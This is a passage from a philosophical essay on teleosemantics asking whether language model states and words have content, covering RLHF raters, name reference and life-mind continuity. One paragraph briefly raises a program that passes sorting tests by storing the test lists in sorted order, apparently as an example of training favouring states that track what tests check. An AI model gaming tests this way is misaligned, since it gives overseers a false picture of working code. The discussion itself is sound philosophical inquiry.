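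Other states seem to concern the text itself. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reports that when a model was shown hundreds of numbers drawn from a distribution, its activity lay along curves that matched the distribution's parameters. These states seem to track the numbers in the prompt. A single model could therefore have some states about text and others about the world.

A sufficiently flexible probe can mislead by finding a pattern that plays no part in how the model works, so researchers need controls, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses controlled linear probes to look for states that resemble beliefs. But even a reliable probe may detect a by-product, just as doctors learn about the heart from the sound it makes, although its function is to pump blood.

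Interventions can distinguish by-products from states the model uses, because changing a by-product should not change what the model does. They are less helpful for deciding what a state is about. Suppose researchers replace the model's state for Paris with its state for Rome, and the model then answers "Italy". We should expect that answer whether the state is about a city's location, a word's likelihood or raters' approval.

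Seeing what else changes would be more informative. If the model also starts advising visitors to Paris to learn Italian, the state does not just make one word more likely. However, the state could still be about what people *say* about Paris, since people who say a city is in Italy usually also say its inhabitants speak Italian. As with the toad, experiments can show which state matters and how the system uses it, but on a historical theory the state's content also depends on why training favoured it.

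### Facts or raters' beliefs?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) relies on these historical grounds to conclude that pre-trained states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the connection between "Paris" and "France" as a pattern in how people talk about the world, not in the world itself.

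The claim about fine-tuning challenges the fourth step of the argument from accuracy. Suppose raters compare answers to 100 questions but are mistaken about 10 of them. We can compare a model whose states track the facts with one whose states track the raters' beliefs.

| The model's states track | True answers | Answers the raters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 100 | 90 |
| The raters' beliefs | 90 | 100 |

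Training favours the answers that raters prefer, so where the raters' beliefs differ from the facts, it favours states that track the beliefs. Using several raters may not correct this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that when more than one person ranks an output, developers combine the rankings. If 7 out of 10 raters make the same mistake, the combined ranking may contain it too.

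Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that their example has only accurate raters. But then the facts and the raters' beliefs always agree, and we need some other reason to say that training selected for tracking the facts. The usual reply to Fodor is to ask which of the two made the causal difference, which does not help here because both did. The location of Timbuktu affected what the rater believed, and her belief affected which answer she preferred.

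Even if the paper is right about fine-tuning, a fine-tuned model's states may not be only about text. What people believe is a fact outside language, so states whose function is to track people's beliefs would be about something in the world. The state for Paris would then be about people's opinions of where Paris is, not about Paris. This conclusion is stranger than the familiar claim that language models represent only words, but it follows more naturally from how developers train them.

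The paper also argues that a system can have some kinds of competence, including understanding, without having states that are about the world. If so, a model's good answers about Paris are not much evidence that any of its states are about Paris.

### Selection for adequate language

Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but thinks it is the wrong kind. A frog's detector responds to flies and serves the frog's own need to eat, whereas a language model's states respond only to text and are selected for satisfying other people. Even when a rater judges whether an answer is true, she compares the text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number.

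Cojocariu also objects to treating a model's causal link to the world as similar to a frog's. If we remove the fly, the frog's detector stops responding. But a model's states for "fire" depend on texts people wrote about past fires, and they do not change when a fire starts or goes out. He imagines settlers on Mars who use a model trained on Earth. For them, "outside" soon comes to suggest a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air. Its associations change only when developers train it on texts the settlers have written.

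The example shows that the model's states change with texts, not with its surroundings. But human beliefs can be out of date too. Someone who has had no news for a year may believe that a former president is still in office, and her belief is about him even if she has never seen him. Also, if the model's states were only about which words occurred together on Earth, moving the model to Mars would not make them wrong. We can call its advice mistaken only if we take it to be about going outside.

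Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps, which can be accurate even if its maker never visited the terrain. A map copied from a map of the terrain is also a map of the terrain, so the comparison does not show that the model's states are about other texts. It also does not show that those states have original content, because a map's content comes from people.

A better version of the objection concerns the whole system. People can think about presidents they have never seen because they have mechanisms for forming concepts, which selection favoured partly for keeping track of things people did encounter. If a language model learns only from text, no part of it has been selected for dealing with things directly. Teleosemantics does not require direct contact with everything a system represents, but perhaps some of the system's functions must come from success in dealing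 with things, not only in talking about them.

### The state for "Paris is in France"

We can test these views on the state that makes "France" likely when the model answers a question about Paris. Suppose that the state is active in three situations:

| Situation | "This word is likely" | "Raters would approve" | "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an ordinary question | True | True | True |
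| The text is a spoof guidebook full of wrong answers, and raters want the truth | False | True | True |
| A secret treaty has just given Paris to Belgium | True | True | False |

Neander's theory is based on how a system produces its states, so what a model's state represents depends on what selection favoured the model for responding to. The words in the prompt cause the state, and the location of Paris is a more distant cause because it affected what people wrote. The state is about Paris only if selection favoured responding to the words as a means of responding to Paris, in the way that responding to light is a means of responding to a tomato. But pre-training favoured matching the words whether or not they were true. The state therefore seems to represent that the text is the kind that "France" usually continues, which is close to "this word is likely". Ratings do not obviously change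 this result, since raters respond to the model's answers and do not add a new cause of the state. Neander intended her theory only for perception, but reading the prompt is the closest thing that a text-only model has to perceiving.

On a theory based on use, a state's content depends on what its consumer's response needed in order to succeed in the past. The consumer here is the part of the network that turns the state into a probability for "France". In pre-training, its response succeeded when the text continued with "France", so the content is again "this word is likely". In preference training, it succeeded when raters approved of the answer.

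Every state that this training favoured needed the raters' approval, including the state for "Rome is in Italy", just as everything selection favoured in the frog had to help it reproduce. So "raters would approve" cannot be a state's whole content. Millikan's theory also requires a mapping rule. The rule could pair the states for Paris and Rome with where these cities are, or with where raters *believe* they are.

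Artiga proposes that a state represents whichever candidate best explains the others. This favours the rule about locations. The fact that Paris is in France explains why people write that it is, why "France" is a likely word and why raters approve of it, but the raters' approval does not explain where Paris is. So for well-known facts, there is a reasonable case that the state's content is "Paris is in France".

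The case is weaker when writers and raters share a false belief. Suppose they all think a certain river rises in Spain, when it rises in Portugal. Their belief, rather than the river, explains both the texts and the approval. If we applied Artiga's proposal to each state separately, the model's state for the river would correctly represent what people believe, and repeating the myth would not be an error. To count it as an error, we need to apply the rule about locations to the whole set of states. But that rule explains only the successes in which raters were right, while the rule about beliefs explains all of them. So a model's history of learning from texts and ratings does not clearly favour "Paris is in France" over "people believe that Paris is in France" as the content of its state. Bergman's approach would allow the state to have both contents.

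Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats language models as models in the sense used in philosophy of science, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed. This claim is about what the whole model represents, so it could be true even if particular states inside the model are about Paris.

### Rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion

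The rule about raters' beliefs is plausible because raters decide what training favours, but some training doesn't involve raters. Suppose developers train a model to write programs by running each program and rewarding the model only if the program passes certain tests. Suppose also that one of the model's internal states becomes active when a loop in the program will repeat ten times. If training favoured this state because it led to working programs, past successes depended on how often the loops really repeated, not on whether anyone would have miscounted or which words usually appear in programs. In that case, "raters would approve" is not a candidate for the state's content.

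There are other candidates for what the model's states represent. If a program is supposed to sort any list but is tested on only three, it can pass by storing those three lists in sorted order. Training could then favour states that track what the tests check instead of whether the program sorts lists. A similar problem arises over what the bacteria's magnets represent. The difficulty is real, but it arises for animals too, so it gives no special reason to think that the model's states are about text.

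Formal proofs are a less clear case. A program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and the result does not depend on what mathematicians believe. But a formal proof is a string of symbols, and its validity depends on their order. As with Othello, someone could argue that the model's states are about a property of the string. Running a program is different because it is a physical process in a computer.

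Neither kind of training would change the state for Paris, because the location of Paris doesn't affect whether a program runs or a proof is valid. For training to change that state, the model's success would have to depend on geography. For example, a model that books journeys online might be rewarded only when the traveller's phone shows that she has reached her hotel in Paris. If the model sent her to Paris, Texas, it would get no reward, whatever people believed about the two cities. There would be a much stronger case that a state favoured by this training was about Paris.

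Acting through tools makes this difference only if the results affect training. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so its states gained no new functions. In 2026 they contrasted SayCan with robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's bodily states and its actions. Suppose a state in such a robot guides its hand to a cup, and training favoured that state because the hand then reached the cup. The cup's position explains this success in much the same way as an insect's position explains a frog's success in catching it.

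The robot's states might not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead a system to track features that matter for prediction, reward or control but people have no word for. A state might represent how easily the robot's particular hand could grip an object. When a system combines a language model with a separate memory and tools, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system.

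Training of this kind answers part of Cojocariu's objection, because it tests the robot's states against cups rather than against what people say about cups. But the robot needs nothing from the cup, whereas a frog that misses a fly goes hungry. If functions must serve the needs of the system that has them, the robot's states still lack the right kind of function.

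## Can a machine or its words take their meaning from designers and speakers?

Most machines have no needs of their own, but the people who make and use them do. A fuel gauge does not need fuel, yet its needle is wrong if it points to "full" when the tank is empty, because its maker designed it to show how much fuel is left. Perhaps a language model could likewise get a standard of correctness from its developers, or its words could get one from the people who used them before.

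### How a gauge gets its function

An engineer might design a fuel gauge so that drivers can see how much fuel they have left. On Millikan's theory, the gauge has a derived proper function, as the chameleon's new pattern does.

1. Her intention has a proper function of its own, which is to bring about what she intends. In this case, that is for drivers to see how much fuel they have left.
2. The intention normally performs this function by leading her to make a suitable device.
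3. She makes the gauge because of the intention, so the gauge has the derived function of letting drivers see how much fuel they have left.

If a designer wires a fuel gauge wrongly and the needle never moves, Millikan can still say that the gauge has its function. This holds even if it is the first fuel gauge anyone has built, because a derived function does not require this gauge, or any earlier one, to have worked. By contrast, the gauge in Dretske's whirlwind car works perfectly but has no function, since no intention produced it.

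The first step is open to dispute. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) accepts that intentions plausibly have proper functions, but denies that this is the only reason they are purposeful. If that is right, the gauge still gets its function from the engineer's purpose, but a history of selection can't fully explain her purpose.

### Derived functions and borrowed content

The needle's content is borrowed, because it depends on a thought the engineer had about fuel. But not everything with a derived function has borrowed content, even though philosophers use the word "derived" for both. Meera's concept of her neighbour Ana gets its function from a mechanism for forming concepts, which evolved without anyone choosing it or thinking about what it was for. So although the concept's function is derived, its content does not come from anyone else's thoughts. If Roloff is right that every theory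 of selected functions needs derived ones, many human thoughts may also have derived functions without borrowed content.

In 1987, Daniel Dennett argued for a more radical conclusion, that nobody has the special kind of content that is supposed to set people apart from machines. In his example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep until then in a capsule and build a robot around it for protection. The robot can move about, find energy and make plans you could not have foreseen. Its states might seem to have only borrowed content, because it exists to serve your purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot borrows its content from you, then you borrow yours from natural selection.

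The usual reply is that the robot's designer was thinking about the future, whereas genes don't think about anything. A designer's purpose already has content, so a machine can derive its content from that purpose, but natural selection has no content to pass on. This is a good reply for human thoughts, but it does not settle what to say about the robot.

Suppose that in 2300 the robot learns to avoid a fungus that eats its cables. Nobody has ever thought about this fungus, so the robot's state for it can't have copied its content from a thought of yours. If learning can confer functions by itself, as Dretske and Garson believe, your purposes only help explain why the robot exists. But if the state gets its function from the robot's learning mechanism, and the mechanism gets its function from your intentions, the content still depends on your thoughts. The same reasoning would imply that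 even the learned thoughts of the genetically engineered people discussed earlier get their content from the engineers. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to think that learning can confer functions by itself.

### When the sources disagree

A machine can also end up doing something its designers did not intend. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a program that a bank trains to flag loans that borrowers will not repay. The programmers at first penalise every mistake equally, then start penalising each mistake according to how much money it costs.

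Suppose 10 out of 100 borrowers default, 2 on large loans that cost the bank £100,000 each and 8 on small loans that cost £1,000 each. The original program flags all 8 small loans but only one large one. The retrained program flags only the 2 large ones. Neither flags any loan that the borrower repays.

| Program | Errors if a flag means "will default" | Errors if it means "will default at great cost" | Loss from defaults it missed |
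|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 | £100,000 |
| Retrained | 8 | 0 | £8,000 |

Cappelen and Dever suggest that a retrained program of this kind may have become a detector of costly defaults, in which case it is not making more mistakes than before. In their example, the programmers change the training on purpose. But suppose the programmers still wanted a detector of all defaults and changed the penalties by accident. Their intention would then support interpreting a flag as "default", while the training would support interpreting it as "costly default".

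A historical theorist can say that the flags have both functions, just as a word keeps its usual function when a speaker uses it for an unusual purpose. A missed default on a small loan would then be an error by the designers' standard but not by the standard set by training. Which standard matters may depend on what we want to explain. The bank's staff read a flag as a message, so its meaning for them plausibly depends on what the programmers told them it meant. But nobody designed the program's internal states one by one, so training is a better guide to what those states are for.

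Labelling can cause a similar conflict. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a programmer called Pat labels thousands of past customers as high or low risk but wrongly marks three of them as high risk. The program might represent the property Pat intended to mark, or the property that all the customers labelled high risk share, which is being high risk *or* being one of those three people.

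Cappelen and Dever propose to settle such questions by choosing the interpretation that gives the program's interpreters the most knowledge. They leave open whether a machine's purpose comes from its designers, from whatever counts as its own survival, or from the goals of people and machine together. Their rule for choosing interpretations is sensible for people who have to rely on the program, but it makes content depend on what interpreters care about, so the content it assigns is not original.

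Training can even leave the designers unsure what they have made. If the programmers reward the program only when the bank does well overall, we might say that a flag means "bad for the bank". Cappelen and Dever object that a human adviser who said he looks for what is "bad for the bank" in an application would be holding something back. The bank's interests explain why he looks for a certain feature, but not which feature it is.

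### Words that keep their functions

Unlike the bank's flags, a language model's outputs are made of words that people were already using. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that a model's words can therefore be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts.

Suppose someone asks a model about the history of logic, and it answers that Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The answer is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Suppose also that nobody had written such a sentence before, so the model is not repeating anyone's mistake.

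The example comes from *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023), which first uses it to make a point about people. Luke has never heard of Peano until he reads this false claim in a very short article. If he then texts it to a friend, he has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's word can refer to Peano too, because the history of a name's use in a community connects it with a person. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing.

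Grindrod uses Millikan's account of language to explain what is wrong with the ants' sentence. On this account, grammatical forms have stabilising functions, just as words do. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, which they do through a mapping rule. A sentence's meaning on a particular occasion depends on the history of these functions, not on any accompanying thought. The functions of words do not help explain the ants' marks, but they do help explain why the model produces the word "Peano", because it learned from texts in which people used the name to talk about Peano.

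On this view, the model's sentence has the function of giving the reader a true belief, but fails to do so. It has this function even though nobody had written the sentence before, because the mapping rule also covers new sentences.

Grindrod denies that the same is true of a much simpler program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. He thinks the program's analysis of text is too shallow to capture why people reproduced the words. This argument seems doubtful for single words, since a photocopier analyses nothing but the words on a photocopied page keep their meaning. It is more convincing for whole sentences, because if the simple program produced the sentence about Peano, the words would form a sentence largely by luck. A language model uses grammatical forms much as people do, so there is a better case that its sentence has a function as a whole.

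### Do words need a speaker's intention?

Some critics think that words refer only if someone intends to refer with them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this requirement in reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that people, not words, refer. Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks to interpret, and in their view the difference is that we suspect that Luke intended something.

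Baggio and Murphy recognise that denying reference to a model's words would make it harder to criticise a biography the model had written. If "Peano" in the model's output refers to nobody, then a claim that Peano taught in Bologna is false only under an interpretation that some reader gives it.

Grindrod replies that intentions may be needed to establish a convention but not to follow it once it exists. This is plausible for "Peano" but less so for words whose reference changes with the situation. Baggio and Murphy ask what "here" could refer to in a model's output, since it is unclear where the model is. Grindrod accepts that explaining such words will take more work. Names raise a milder version of the problem, because several people can share one. He mentions a proposal that later conversation could settle which of them a name referred to.

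### Koch's communication chains

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* relies on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, a baby's parents name him, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him. Koch argues that a language model can pick up names in this way from the texts it learns from. So the model's sentence is about Peano, and it is false. The chain supplies only the name, not the claim, so again it makes no difference that nobody had written the sentence before.

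However, Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she learned it from. Otherwise, someone who called his pet aardvark "Napoleon" would be talking about the emperor. If a model has no intentions, something else has to keep its use of the name connected with earlier uses. Millikan's stabilising functions could do this, since the model reproduces "Peano" partly because the name has helped people talk about Peano.

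Chains also help less with the other words in the sentence. Baggio and Murphy ask what "mathematics" could trace back to, since there is no object that someone could have pointed to and named. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that chains suit names, while a model's internal representations may fix the meanings of other words, such as colour words. Millikan's theory has an advantage here because "proved" and "incomplete" can have functions, as "Peano" can.

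Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial, and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch has since defended the appeal to Kripke.

### The design-intention account

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) agrees with Koch that a model's words can refer but denies that they do so through communication chains. He argues that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what the books mean.

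The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model goes on to use the word and the person counting does not. Wheeler also supports his description of training with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. According to one answer he prints, its accuracy comes from published documents and not from introspection, so the answers add little independent evidence.

Wheeler holds that a model's sentences are true or false because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. He compares it to a thermostat, which has no intentions but whose temperature display can be true because somebody designed it to show truths. Names can work this way too. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either of them in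 mind.

The false sentence about Peano is then like the needle of the gauge that never worked, because the model was supposed to produce a truth and failed. This seems right if the developers designed the model to answer factual questions. If they had designed it to write fiction, the same sentence would still be about Peano, but it would not be an error by their standard. So the developers' intention that the model produce truths explains why the sentence is a mistake better than it explains why the name refers to Peano.

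To explain that, Wheeler suggests that a model treats a name as something like a detailed description. "Peano" might stand for the Italian mathematician who wrote a famous set of axioms for arithmetic, and so on. This works for Peano because people have written a lot about him. It would not work for someone in Luke's position, because the only description he has fits Gödel. Wheeler could answer that designers want a model to use names as people do. But then "Peano" refers to Peano because people use it that way, so the account depends on the history of human usage that Koch describes.

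Wheeler also holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not be stating truths, since nobody designed it or trained it on human writing. Koch and Grindrod would presumably agree, except about names the duplicate copied from a user. If a user asked what Peano proved, the "Peano" in its answer might be copied from the question, and so could have the usual history.

### Cappelen and Dever on names

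Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of reference are too closely modelled on people, and look for looser versions that could apply to machines. For names, they adapt Gareth Evans's idea that a speaker associates each name with a body of information. The name refers to the *dominant source* of this information, even if some of it is false. Most of the information a model associates with "Peano" comes, through many writers, from Peano himself, so the sentence is about him and is false.

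Evans's idea allows a name to change its reference. In his example, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him and call the newcomer "Turnip". As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him.

We can use this to distinguish the four accounts. Suppose the writers of many websites confuse Gödel with Peano and start to describe Gödel's life and work under the name "Peano". A model trained on these websites then produces the same sentence.

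| Account | The sentence after ordinary training | The sentence after training on the confused websites |
|---|---|---|
| Grindrod's use of Millikan | False | False, unless the name has acquired a new function |
| Koch's communication chains | False | False, if the writers meant to use the name for Peano |
| Wheeler's design intentions | False | True if descriptions decide, false if the original human usage does |
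| Cappelen and Dever's dominant source | False | True, if Gödel is now the dominant source |

It seems more natural to say that the websites have misinformed the model about Peano than that they have made its sentence true. This favours Koch and Grindrod. Cappelen and Dever could reply that dominance depends partly on what interpreters care about, not only on which source supplies the most information. On that view, a historian who wanted to know about Peano would have a reason to count the sentence as false.

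On all four accounts, the sentence has borrowed content, as it would in a book. So the fact that a model's sentence is about Peano is not evidence that any of the model's internal states are about him. It also does not follow that the model has *claimed* anything about him. Cappelen and Dever do not try to settle whether machines can make assertions, and one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category. But a sentence can be false even if nobody has asserted it, just as a thermostat's display can be false although the thermostat has not made a claim.

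## Does content that depends on function tie mind to life?

A book can contain a false sentence about Peano without being alive, because living people gave its words their meaning. Such borrowed content is compatible with the view that minds depend on life. The view is challenged only if something that isn't alive can have original content, meaning content it doesn't get from others. Whether teleosemantics allows this depends on which kinds of history confer functions. Philosophers also mean several different things when they say that mind depends on life.

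### Weak and strong continuity

The standard definitions come from a 1994 paper by Peter Godfrey-Smith, which Oest (2024) quotes in *Life-mind continuity*. They amount to this:

- *Weak continuity*: Anything that has a mind is alive, but some living things have no mind.
- *Strong continuity*: Life and mind share a basic pattern of organisation, and the functional properties characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life.

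Sims (2020), in *A Strong Continuity of Life and Mind*, attributes much the same pair of theses to Godfrey-Smith's 1996 book.

Oest points out that strong continuity need not imply weak continuity, despite their names. Godfrey-Smith wrote in 1994 that anything which thinks "must have a lot of what it takes to be alive", but a thing could have a lot of what it takes without being alive. For example, a robot might look for energy and keep its temperature steady, yet be unable to grow or repair itself. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he meant a version of strong continuity that does imply weak continuity.

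Other authors use the labels differently. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), Evan Thompson states the continuity thesis as the claim that we need the same concepts of individuality, agency, sense-making and value to explain both life and mind. Kirchhoff and Froese (2017), in *Where There is Life There is Mind*, defend a strong thesis that, as their title suggests, being alive is enough to have a mind. But in Wiese and Friston's *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind* (2021), the claim that every living system has a basic mind is part of the *weak* thesis. So "weak continuity" can mean that only living things have minds, or it can imply that all living things have minds.

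It is clearer to separate four claims:

- *Sufficiency*: Everything that is alive has a mind.
- *Necessity*: Everything that has a mind is alive.
- *Shared organisation*: Minds are organised in an enriched version of the way living things are.
- *Origin*: Minds arose from the capacities of living things.

Godfrey-Smith's weak thesis holds that everything with a mind is alive but not everything alive has a mind, while Kirchhoff and Froese hold that life is both necessary and sufficient for mind. Neither the necessity claim nor the sufficiency claim follows from the view that life and mind share an organisation, and neither implies that view. For instance, every living thing on some planet might have a mind only because the conditions there had killed everything without one. Oest distinguishes thirteen possible versions of continuity between life and mind by combining claims about which things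 have minds with claims about which properties life and mind share.

Teleosemantics is a theory of content, not of minds. We therefore assume for now that a mind needs at least some states with original content, so that we can test the four claims against the theory.

### Is life enough for a mind?

On the major versions of teleosemantics, being alive is not enough for content. Most things with functions, such as hearts and roots, represent nothing. A bacterium may well contain signals that one part makes and another uses, and on a liberal theory like Millikan's, these signals would have content. But they would have it because of what such signals did for the bacterium's ancestors, not because the bacterium is alive. A living cell that formed by chance would have no contentful states at first. And if insulin can have content, having some contentful states may not be enough for having a mind.

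Kirchhoff and Froese think that appeals to selection put the origin of mind too late, because the first organisms had no history of selection and so would have had no minds. They also imagine the first living thing dividing into several clones, some of which die when their surroundings change. If selection gives minds only to the survivors, physically identical cells could differ in whether they have minds.

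The objection about clones is not very strong. On an etiological theory, a thing's functions depend on what earlier things of its type did, not on whether it survives. The heart of a young mouse eaten by an owl had the same function as the heart of its surviving sister. The clones have the same ancestors, so they have the same functions, whichever of them die.

The objection about the first organisms is better, and resembles the problem of the first mutant. But Kirchhoff and Froese attribute only "basic" minds to these organisms, with states that are directed at things without being true or false. Teleosemantics could therefore be right that the first organisms had no contentful states, even if Kirchhoff and Froese are right that these organisms had minds. The remaining disagreement is over whether a mind needs content.

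### Is life necessary for a mind?

If content requires functions in Neander's sense, which only organisms and their parts can have, then anything with a mind is alive. But if training can also confer functions, teleosemantics gives no general reason to deny that a network could have contentful states.

Even a theory that traces all functions back to natural selection may not make life necessary for content. Suppose engineers map the neurons of a frog's prey detector and reproduce their connections in a computer that controls a mechanical tongue. They copy this arrangement because it has helped frogs catch prey. On Millikan's theory, the copy could inherit the function of detecting prey, although the computer isn't alive. Oest's classification allows for this kind of case, where mind begins in living things but continues in something that isn't alive. Swampman, by contrast, is alive but has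 no history of selection.

The verdicts on particular cases depend on which view of function we accept. The table shows whether each thing, or its parts, has functions. The entry for Swampman applies to his first minute.

| What confers functions | Bacterium | Swampman | Trained network | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection only | Yes, because its parts do what helped its ancestors to reproduce | No, because he has no ancestors | No, because training is not natural selection | No, because it did not evolve |
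| Any selection | Yes, because natural selection counts | No, because nothing has selected any part of him | Yes, if training counts as selection | Yes, if makers copied the design because earlier ones worked |
| Selection or design | Yes, through natural selection | No, because nothing selected or designed him | Yes, through design and perhaps training | Yes, because people designed it to control temperature |
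| Self-maintenance | Yes, because its parts maintain it and it maintains them | Almost at once, because his body starts to maintain its organs | No, because it does not make or repair its parts | No, for the same reason |

Only the bacterium has functions on every view. On the three views in the upper rows, life is not sufficient even for functions, because Swampman is alive but has none. Only the first and last views exclude both the network and the thermostat, so they are the natural choices for someone who thinks that life is necessary for mind.

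The claim that meaningful content requires a biological history faces a stronger challenge from the view that any kind of selection can confer functions than from the view that design can. The content that a thermostat's reading has by design is only borrowed from its designers' intentions. If any kind of selection can confer functions, though, a neural network might have functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions.

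### Shared organisation and shared origins

Teleosemantics uses the notion of function to explain both hearts and beliefs. On Millikan's theory, a belief has a function, as a heart does, but also a producer, a consumer and a mapping rule. These additions help make sense of the idea that mind is an *enriched* version of life, an idea Oest says nobody has properly explained.

Michael Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind*, gives an example of organisation that life and mind might share. When a cell makes a protein, one mechanism copies part of a gene and another uses the copy to assemble the protein. Wheeler thinks it is reasonable to say that the genetic material represents what the cell is to make, even though genes alone don't determine how an organism develops. In the Mississippi alligator, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg produces a male or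 a female. Similarly, a driver might get to San Jose by remembering a map, or rely partly on road signs. In both development and action, an internal representation can guide the process together with outside factors. Genes have no minds, so life and mind could share this kind of organisation even if many living things are mindless.

However, this falls short of strong continuity in Godfrey-Smith's sense. His thesis is about organisation, whereas etiological functions depend on history, which is why Swampman's organs have none at first. Non-living things can also have producers and consumers. Mann and Pain describe a car whose sensor tracks the light outside and turns on the headlights when it gets dark. If the sensor fails, the headlights may stay off at night. So even if life and mind share this organisation, that gives us no reason to think that only living things can have minds.

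The claim about origins is the easiest to accept. The minds we know of presumably developed from simpler capacities, such as a bacterium's ability to swim towards sugar. Some differences between minds and other living things may still be differences in kind. Oest reports Danièle Moyal-Sharrock's objection that Hutto and Myin's view creates a gap between other animals and humans, whose truth-telling practices give them contentful thoughts. Erik Myin and Jasper van den Herik replied that a gradual process can produce a new kind of ability. Teleosemantics makes the gap smaller because it attributes content to the states of many animals without language.

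How minds arose on Earth does not settle where else they could arise. A language model also owes its abilities to living things, since people built the computers and wrote the texts it learned from. If a network had a mind, that mind would, in this loose sense, also have arisen from the capacities of living things.

### Is anything at stake for a network?

Defenders of a closer tie between life and mind can reply that training, unlike natural selection, happens only because living designers have chosen goals for the network. They can add that nothing is at stake for the network if it fails.

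Kirchhoff and Froese make the underlying argument using the example of a thermostat. The temperature a thermostat should maintain, such as 20 °C, is correct only because its designers or users chose it. Human bodies also regulate their temperature, but nobody chose 37 °C. The enzymes that control metabolism work best at about this temperature, and a person whose temperature moves too far from it will die. Overheating can also destroy a thermostat, but a thermostat does no work to stay in existence, whereas an organism constantly renews itself and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings.

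We can extend the argument to networks as follows:

1. A state has original content only if the standard that makes it correct belongs to the system itself.
2. A standard belongs to a system only if it comes from what the system must do to stay in existence.
3. A network does not have to do anything to stay in existence. Its weights remain on a disk whether its answers are right or wrong.
4. The standards for its states come instead from the designers who chose what training would reward.
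5. So its states have at most borrowed content.

The claim about designers confuses where a function came from with what makes it the thing's function. We can separate the two by imagining that there was no designer but everything afterwards happened the same way. If a thermostat came together by chance, nothing would make 20 °C the correct temperature. A robot might instead be trained by a program that strengthens whatever states lead its hand to a cup. If that program had come together by chance, the training could still have gone exactly the same way, and the robot would still have those states because they had led its hand to cups. So what happened in training makes this the states' function, even though the designer helps explain how they got it.

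The same is true of some animals. Suppose a handler trains a dog to find explosives by throwing a ball for it whenever it succeeds. The handler chose the goal, and the dog would be just as well off if he had trained it to find cinnamon. But if the dog sits down beside a suitcase that contains only soap, it is natural to say that the dog has made a mistake, and we need not think that its state borrows its content from the handler. A defender of the argument could point out that the dog is alive and wants the ball. Both are true, but the training, rather than either of these facts, explains why the dog's state is about explosives and not cinnamon.

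Training on raters' preferences is a harder case, because the raters' judgements are part of the training itself. But the raters affected the weights through their choices of response, and training would have gone the same way if a mechanism without thoughts had made the same choices. This suggests that the network's states could have functions without deriving content from the raters' thoughts, although it would remain unclear what the states were about.

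The second premise is also doubtful. Pacific salmon find the stream where they hatched partly by its smell, then breed there and die. A salmon can be right about which stream is its own even though acting on this leads to its death. So whether the salmon is right doesn't depend on what it must do to survive.

Kirchhoff and Froese could accept this. They think that at first everything that does not kill an organism is good for it, and that a history of selection is needed to direct the organism at particular things. On their account, an organism must have something at stake to be directed at anything, but having something at stake does not determine what a state is directed at. Teleosemanticists can then ask why an organism must have something at stake if selection already provides a standard of correctness.

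Perhaps having something at stake matters for wanting or feeling, rather than for being right or wrong. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* develops the view that subjective experience is based in cognitive processes that belong to a metabolism. If he is right, a network without a metabolism might have true and false states but no experiences.

It is also uncertain whether only living things can have something at stake. On Thompson's account, as Michael Wheeler interprets it, a system is cognitive if it maintains itself and adjusts its behaviour to stay viable, as bacteria do when they swim towards glucose. To be alive, it must also produce its own physical boundary, such as a cell membrane. A robot with no living parts could therefore be cognitive. Thompson seems to think such a robot's purposes would have to come from outside, because it does not produce such a boundary. But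 Wheeler argues that a system whose processes keep each other going may already have purposes of its own, and it is hard to see what the physical boundary adds. If so, the argument from stakes ties minds to self-maintenance and not strictly to life.

### What would a contentful network refute?

If only organisms and their parts have the functions that content requires, teleosemantics supports weak but not strong continuity as Godfrey-Smith defines them. Anything with a mind would then be alive, some living things would have no mind, and nothing would follow about whether life and mind share an organisation. On this view of functions, teleosemantics also supports only weak continuity if "strong continuity" means that life is sufficient for mind. But it does not support weak continuity as Wiese and Friston define it, because it does not support the claim that every living system has a basic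 mind.

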